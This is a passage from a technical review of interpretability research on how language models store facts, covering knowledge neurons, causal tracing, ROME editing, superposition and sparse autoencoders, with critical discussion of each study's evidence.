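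This algebra holds for any layer of this kind, even one with random weights. If $x$ is a single number, the keys are 1 and −1, and both values are 1, the layer outputs $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. Pizza networks rely on this calculation, and nobody would call it a memory. The lookup account therefore needs evidence that a trained model's keys match recognisable patterns and that its values promote words that fit those patterns.

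Geva and colleagues looked for this evidence in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65–80% of the fragments. In the lower layers, the fragments often shared their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The researchers did not repeat the exercise with random directions in place of the keys, so it is hard to know how many patterns the students would have found anyway.

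The evidence about values is thinner. The researchers multiplied each value by the matrix that produces the logits to find the word it promotes most, then checked whether that word came next in the fragment that activated the neuron most. It almost never did in layers 1–10, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give about 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but most neurons don't show it. The lower layers' values may be in a form that the final matrix can't decode. One of the clearest cases is a neuron in layer 15 that promotes "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 fragments that activated it most.

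A typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the word the whole layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron. So if the layer is a lookup, it adds up hundreds of partial matches and rarely finds one entry that contains the answer.

### Neurons for particular facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They score a neuron with normal activation $\bar{w}$ by

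$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

where $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $\alpha\bar{w}$. The whole search has four steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the same fact in different words.
2. For each prompt, raise each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and add up the gradients to estimate the score.
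3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Discard neurons that too few of the prompts have in common, because they may respond to the wording.

The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

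These results are weaker than they look. Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off in the last step until it left two to five neurons on average, so the small number was partly their choice. Also, integrating a derivative gives the difference between the endpoints, so the score is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero. Unsurprisingly, zeroing the chosen neurons together lowers the probability too.

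Fresh text from the web is a better test. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 where the hidden word completed the fact, and about 0.02 in sentences that mentioned the subject but had a random word hidden. A neuron that simply promotes the word "Dublin" might show the same difference, but the neurons for Ireland's capital activated strongly on sentences that called Dublin the capital and weakly on some that only mentioned both places.

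The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

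1. In the clean run, they save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one clean activation back.

The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. When the researchers froze the feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those layers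 affect the answer through later feed-forward layers.

On their account, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall the subject's properties at its last token, and attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. (Here a key is the whole pattern of neuron activations for a subject, not the row of weights belonging to one neuron.) Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

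1. To find the key $k_*$, put 50 short random texts before "Space Needle" and average the neurons' activations at its last token.
2. To find the value $v_*$, search by gradient descent for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace $W$ with a matrix that turns the key into the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

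Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that normally occur, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

Meng and colleagues tested the edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements. Each score is the share of prompts on which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

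| Method | New answer | New answer, reworded prompt | Old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME worked best when it edited the middle layers at the subject's last token, and its results on reworded prompts were best at layer 18. These locations matched the causal tracing results, which the researchers took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

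The edits show that a middle layer can carry a new fact, but not that it held the old one. Any matrix $W$ can be described as storing key–value pairs, since one can take any vectors $k_i$ as keys and define the values as $v_i = Wk_i$. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that any linear operation can work as a key–value store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) starts from the same observation and applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

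### Editing facts where tracing does not find them

If ROME works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J gets right. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

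This is consistent with the match that Meng and colleagues found, because they compared averages over many facts. The middle layers can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose where to edit it. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and its successor normally edit.

The 94.7% is hard to interpret because ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The argument from editing to storage still fails, since a method that works in almost every layer can't show where the fact was. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when they made editing resemble tracing,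 by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

They suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. For example, if layer 3 adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle" and an edit makes layer 10 add 8 to the logit for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though the old memory is intact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the original fact. The same problem came up in the dispute over dormant pathways, where a swap could control the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

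Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as an answer to a different question, namely where the model's activations carry the information. Tracing helped identify the subject's last token as important, and ROME works better on average when applied there. This defence is fair, but carrying information is not the same as storing it in the weights. Tracing also usually restores several neighbouring layers together, so it can't easily single out one layer.

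### Grammar, synonyms and rewording

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Switching off the plural neuron also made "several" and "both", which the search hadn't used, less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which can describe something singular but more often appears with plurals. However, switching off the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word.

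Niu et al. (2024) conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns in how words occur together, which they don't consider knowledge. Their tests of ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, support this conclusion. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

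These results don't refute the lookup account. A lookup with an entry for "Canada" shouldn't respond to "Ottawa", and Meng and colleagues had already reported that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. From the start, Geva and colleagues had found neurons that respond to surface wording. But the results do count against the idea that an entry contains a fact in the ordinary sense, which someone could recall in either direction and in any words.

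Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption that different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. (This is a different Chen from the one who found several circuits in GPT-2.) They searched separately for each wording, then calculated the share of neurons that turned up more than once. Under all three search methods, 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B fell below the researchers' consistency threshold, compared with 42% in GPT-2. Even the facts above the threshold had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19 in Llama 3.

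For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the other wordings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1 in Llama 3. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score to 0.40, but also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%.

Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects which neurons to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activations of the relevant neurons fell much more than those of other neurons. They also edited only the neurons that scored consistently high across the wordings. For the inconsistent facts, this raised the score on other wordings to 0.30, while perplexity rose by only 9%.

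That last result could equally support the older account, because the method works by finding neurons that the wordings share, much as Dai and colleagues' final step does. The inconsistency may also come partly from how the neurons were found, since all three methods are versions of the same gradient technique. The new account fits the data better, but it takes more bits to state because it needs a separate list of neurons for each wording, and in the extreme case it would be a table with an entry for every prompt.

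### One neuron per subject, or many layers per fact

Two papers from 2026 look hard to reconcile. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, including Geva, report single neurons that recognise a person or place. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and looked for the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, that neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known subjects.

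Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 cut a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 but barely changed the score for Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all the subjects, and turned on only the named subject's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they turned on another subject's neuron. This is a large effect for one neuron, and judging by the comparison, turning on just any neuron would not produce it.

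These results call for some caution, partly because multiplying an activation by −3 not only removes it but pushes the model in the opposite direction. The researchers also chose the injection strength separately for each subject, from settings as high as 200. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tried. Some neurons may respond to a word rather than a subject. For example, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

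Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the output of one chosen layer directly to the next chosen layer. The layers in between received activations from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process "Angela Merkel".

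They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models. The shortest paths they found averaged 5.91 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial word vectors as a step. About a third of the paths in Llama skipped at least one layer, as did 79% in Qwen. For 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found an alternative path, usually longer and ending in deeper layers.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers, and that the usual picture of facts stored in specific feed-forward layers is misleading. Their account could also explain why editing and tracing give different results, because an edit might work at any necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. But as they acknowledge, a necessary layer might only prepare the subject's vector for a lookup elsewhere. Each of their steps also includes both attention and a feed-forward layer,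 and they don't know whether the models use the alternative paths without intervention. Their results are good evidence that recall takes several steps, but weaker evidence that the fact itself is spread across layers.

The two findings are compatible if an early neuron recognises Obama and later layers supply the facts. Yona and colleagues say something similar, describing their neurons as access points to distributed circuits. On this view, researchers can sometimes find the neuron for a subject, but not a single place that holds everything the model knows about it. (Whether individual neurons are the right units at all is a separate dispute.)

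### Telling a lookup from a calculation

Removing a feed-forward layer would damage recall whether the layer stores answers or processes them, so swapping activations is a better test. If a few neurons hold a country's capital, copying their activations into a prompt about another country should make the model name the first country's capital.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports this test for five pairs of countries. Copying the activations of the top 20 knowledge neurons transferred none of the capitals. The paper describes the layer as a routing computation, in which some neurons control how the layer treats a prediction that earlier parts of the model have made. For instance, given "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model already favoured "moon" before the layer acted. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a fact belonged to the same group of 27 routing neurons. Disabling neurons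 of this kind improved factual recall by 8 percentage points, which would be unexpected if they stored the facts.

*Darkness Visible* notes that some overlap was inevitable because the search picks influential neurons, and routing neurons are influential by definition. The test also used only five pairs, and a fact that depends on many components may not transfer when researchers move only some of them. The result counts against the claim that 20 neurons are enough to carry a capital, but it does not rule out a lookup that uses hundreds.

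Feed-forward layers could work as efficient lookup tables. A complete table of $F$ facts, each with $F$ possible answers, takes about $F\log_2 F$ bits, or roughly 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts and 22,000 for 2,000. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that a transformer block can store facts with a number of parameters that grows at this rate, as long as attention delivers the subject with little enough noise. The paper's formula-built layers needed at most three times as many parameters as trained ones.

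*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to use a fact-storing feed-forward layer, even when the layer's weights are frozen. To do this, the researchers removed the residual connections and held part of the attention mechanism fixed, among other changes. The result therefore doesn't establish that feed-forward layers in ordinary language models work this way, only that a feed-forward layer can.

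The same calculation limits what compression can contribute. If the facts are unrelated, no account of what the layer stores can be much shorter than the table, so a correct memory account would be long. It could still save bits by predicting how the model arranges the table, such as which neurons respond to which subjects. Chen and colleagues found inconsistent neurons, which suggests that a list of a few neurons per fact would need many corrections.

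## Whether neurons or learned features are the right units

Researchers who say that one neuron recognises Barack Obama are assuming that neurons are a sensible way to divide up a layer. This is hard to believe because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. If networks do this, a neuron-by-neuron account uses the wrong units, and researchers should look for the directions instead.

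### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. One arrangement they found is a triangle, which fits three features into two dimensions by placing their directions 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

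The network adds up the directions of whichever features are active. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this total with the feature's direction and applies ReLU. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2, which gives these results:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
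| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, ReLU removes the interference and the feature is recovered perfectly. With two, each is recovered at half strength, and with three they cancel out. The triangle therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on 13.5%, and two or more on 0.7%.

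The toy networks stored more features when the features were rarer. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important when the features were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

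In the triangle, the first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three features, so it looks polysemantic. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. (This is a different Shi from the one who ran hypothesis tests on circuits.) If two features at right angles in two dimensions are both rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

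### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the directions from the activations alone. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature values $z$, then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + c$$

Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the feature values to zero. Some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest values. The directions $d_j$ make up the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than the activation has dimensions. With activations from the triangle network, an SAE could in principle find all three directions, whereas principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, can return only two.

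A transcoder has the same form, but it reads a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer. Each of its features has something like the key and value of a neuron. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward layers. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the reason for this design is that a feature may persist through many layers, and separate transcoders would tend to find it again in each one.

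### Regions and curves

Neurons and dictionary features are both directions, but two other accounts use different units. In a ReLU network, every input switches some neurons on and others off. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs with a given on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Inside that region, the network is a linear function.

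*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes these regions as the basic units. It predicts that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several regions, each with one meaning, and that the boundaries between regions reflect boundaries between meanings. It also predicts that regions determine where a direction can be trusted, so multiplying a feature by a large number to change a model's behaviour may push the activations beyond where the feature's direction is reliable. But $N$ neurons allow up to $2^N$ on/off patterns, or about a million for 20 neurons, so a usable account has to group the regions, and most of the explanation then comes from how they are grouped. Many current language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no exact regions.

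On the manifold account, some features are curves or surfaces. The circles in modular addition are a simple case, since no single direction records where a number lies on its circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curves in language models too. To test whether these curves affect behaviour, the researchers moved activations along them. The models' answers changed smoothly and predictably, for instance when they had to name a colour from its numerical code.

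An SAE can reconstruct a circle by placing many directions around it, each active on a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that dozens of features could be added around one circle before the loss stopped improving. An SAE might therefore fill its dictionary with directions for common curves and miss rarer features. Shi and colleagues note that the known circles lie in planes. These circles are evidence against the claim that all features are one-dimensional, but not against the broader idea that features occupy linear subspaces.

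### Replacing a layer with its description

If a dictionary describes a layer well, the model should still work when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when cross-layer transcoders completely replaced the activations, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts from a large text collection. Researchers normally add a correction for each prompt, which can make the match exact, but a match produced this way is not evidence that the features describe the layer well.

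Narrow tasks are easier for replacement models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders on the prompts for its own tasks, and the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders performed about equally in an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced late layers and got worse when they replaced every layer.

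Cross-layer transcoders look better than ordinary transcoders when researchers trace influence through the features. In an 18-layer language model described by Shi and colleagues, 61% of the influence from input to output ran entirely through features with the cross-layer version, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. The rest passed through corrections. But the cross-layer paths were also shorter, averaging 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, which gave them fewer chances to pass through a correction, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better features.

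Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran the same kind of replacement with neurons. They kept only a layer's most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. At first this was worse than a transcoder. After they trained one linear map to correct the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the activations were still further from the original. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on this measure of predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the layer's output. The result still shows that a better reconstruction need not preserve more of the model's behaviour.

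They also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the later layers of most models they tested, these made up a minority of the dictionary but about half or more of all feature activity. To see which features respond as the layer does, they compared how small changes to the input affect the output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's similarity to the real layer was about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched this, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. (They did not test larger interventions.)

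Neurons also work well as the units of circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline, the layer's output, whose individual coordinates have no special role. Using the neurons' activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. For choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are", around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them did nearly as much damage as ablating every neuron.

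The same researchers used neurons to repeat an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues had done with learned features, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. Both kinds of unit can therefore support the account that the model first identifies the state and then its capital, and a successful intervention doesn't show which kind is right.

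### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part code for activations. The sender transmits a message for each activation and, just once, the dictionary for decoding them all. For each active feature, the message has to give which one it is and how strong it is. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, the message for one activation needs at most about

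$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For one SAE trained on GPT-2, 65 features out of 25,000 are active on a typical token. With 7 bits per value, this comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a message length of 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, still longer than the SAE's message.

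These message lengths don't include the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each take about 134 million bits, and the shorter messages would save that many bits after roughly 34,000 tokens. The 1,405 bits also don't include the bits needed to correct for the 7% of the variation that the SAE leaves unexplained.

To choose a dictionary size, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest dictionaries used few features per image, but specifying which ones took many bits, and the features looked like whole memorised digits. The narrowest needed many features per image, and these looked like small fragments. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes.

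Minimizing description length can also limit unnecessary splitting. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of inputs. An SAE could learn these two, or it could learn three: "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features on average, so an SAE trained for sparsity may learn it. If the two original features are independent, the two-feature dictionary needs 0.94 bits per input to specify which features are active, and the three-feature dictionary needs 0.95. If they occur together on 9% of inputs, the three-feature dictionary needs only 0.60 bits, so the split is worthwhile.

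Curved features can be compared in the same way. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups directions into blocks that become active together, so one label identifies a block. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block contains two directions, naming the same 20 directions separately out of 2,000 takes about 158 bits. In tests on visual concepts, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, which supports multi-dimensional features over single directions.

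The comparison with neurons is less clear. In the Gemma layer, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately gives 20,480 units. At 7 bits per value, sending the 64 most active units takes about 1,365 bits, compared with 1,600 for 64 features from a dictionary of 262,000. Neurons also don't require a new dictionary, but they reconstruct the activations less well, so correcting the errors would take more bits. If only the model's predictions have to be right, neurons with the small linear correction may compress better.

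### Splitting and seeds

If SAEs found a network's true features, training an SAE twice or making it larger should give roughly the same features, with perhaps a few new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a simple case where the data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features to find. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features can score better on the standard training objective than the best dictionary of two. So when a larger SAE splits a feature into finer ones, that isn't evidence that the model makes those distinctions.

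An SAE can also leave gaps in a feature. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most words that begin with "s" but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also carried the information about its first letter. A researcher who looked only at the first feature's strongest examples would have no reason to suspect the gap.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired features across SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. For a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. Larger SAEs overlapped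 less. An older type of SAE, which penalizes feature values during training, was more stable across seeds than the type that keeps only the $k$ largest values. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so any one SAE misses some interpretable features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. Groups of unstable features can also describe a subspace that reappears across SAEs. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with the triangle of directions, and another covers it with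 the same triangle turned by 60°. Each direction is then 60° from the nearest one in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.5, so the two SAEs share no features by the 0.7 rule even though they cover the same plane.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many stable features are simply neurons. When they increased a transcoder's dictionary from 32,000 to a million features, the number of stable features, meaning those that reappeared with a different seed, grew only from 9,800 to 22,000. About 78% of the stable features were neuron features in the smaller dictionary and 48% in the larger. Neurons don't vary with the seed because they are part of the network, so stability alone can't show that they are the right units. But a learned dictionary is supposed to reveal structure that isn't visible in the neurons, and most of what it adds here depends on the seed.

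### Readable features without training

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to pick out the tokens that activate it. In many settings, its scores were close to those for features from trained models, especially with larger models.

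A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives the same word the same initial vector every time, so an SAE can find features for particular words. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the readability scores fell almost to chance. A simple measure of how closely features are tied to particular tokens did separate trained models from random ones. Features in later layers were less tied to a single token in trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in random models. The SAEs may therefore have found something real in the trained models that the readability score doesn't measure.

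*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on readability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72.

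Training could still have moved these random directions a long way towards useful ones. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variation instead of 85% and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing.

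In a more damaging test, Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, which keeps the $k$ largest values, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, and the others almost none. So an SAE can find the true features under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction score doesn't show that it has. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgement of SAEs themselves.

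### Neurons and probes as baselines

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares feed-forward neurons with learned features on a standard benchmark. The two scores below are for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The readability score is similar to the one Heap and colleagues used, and the concept score measures how well a classifier can detect properties such as sentiment from a few units.

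| Units | Readability | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 |
| All neurons, random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 |

Neurons can come close to SAEs on either score, but not on both with the same method. Keeping only the ten most active neurons raises readability nearly to the SAE's level but lowers the concept score below that of a random network. The random network's results also show that little of either score depends on training.

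One of the researchers then judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The researcher judged that 8 neurons, 9 SAE features and 11 transcoder features represented a concept rather than a surface pattern. Including those that represented surface patterns, 14 neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features were readable. The test was small and had only one judge, but it shows no clear advantage for SAEs over neurons.

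*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, had found instead that SAE features were significantly more interpretable than neurons, which often responded in several unrelated contexts. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest why the studies disagree. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when only their strongest activations were considered, but did noticeably worse over a wider range of activations. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning when it is very active and several when it is less active, so an account based on neurons should state the range of activations it covers.

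Another test is whether learned features are useful in practice. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, its main result was that SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, across 113 yes-or-no tasks.

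*Position* (2025) replies that a probe can find only concepts someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE can suggest new ones, such as an unexpected cause of bias in a model's outputs. This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but a weaker one for treating their features as the network's units, because a suggestion can be useful even if the model represents the concept in some other way.

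*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) takes a middle position, describing features as groups of neurons. These groups were about as readable as SAE features and better for steering a model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that feature splitting may sometimes reflect how the model works, because the model combines neurons to represent more specific concepts. Consistent with this, Shabalin and Piotrowski found no single neuron for "red" in the layer of Gemma 3 4B they examined, but some transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded only to that colour.

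### Whether superposition has its own evidence

Finding more features than neurons with an SAE doesn't establish superposition, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size in advance. According to Shi and colleagues, the method assumes that features are single directions, that few are active at once, that each belongs to one layer, and that the data are enough to identify them. A dictionary may reconstruct the activations well because these assumptions are true, but the two clusters and the random networks show that it can also do so for other reasons.

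The assumption that features are directions is also hard to refute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that most papers claim only that some features are linear, so finding a curved feature doesn't contradict them. The survey recommends making the claim about one named feature at a time, so that an experiment could refute it.

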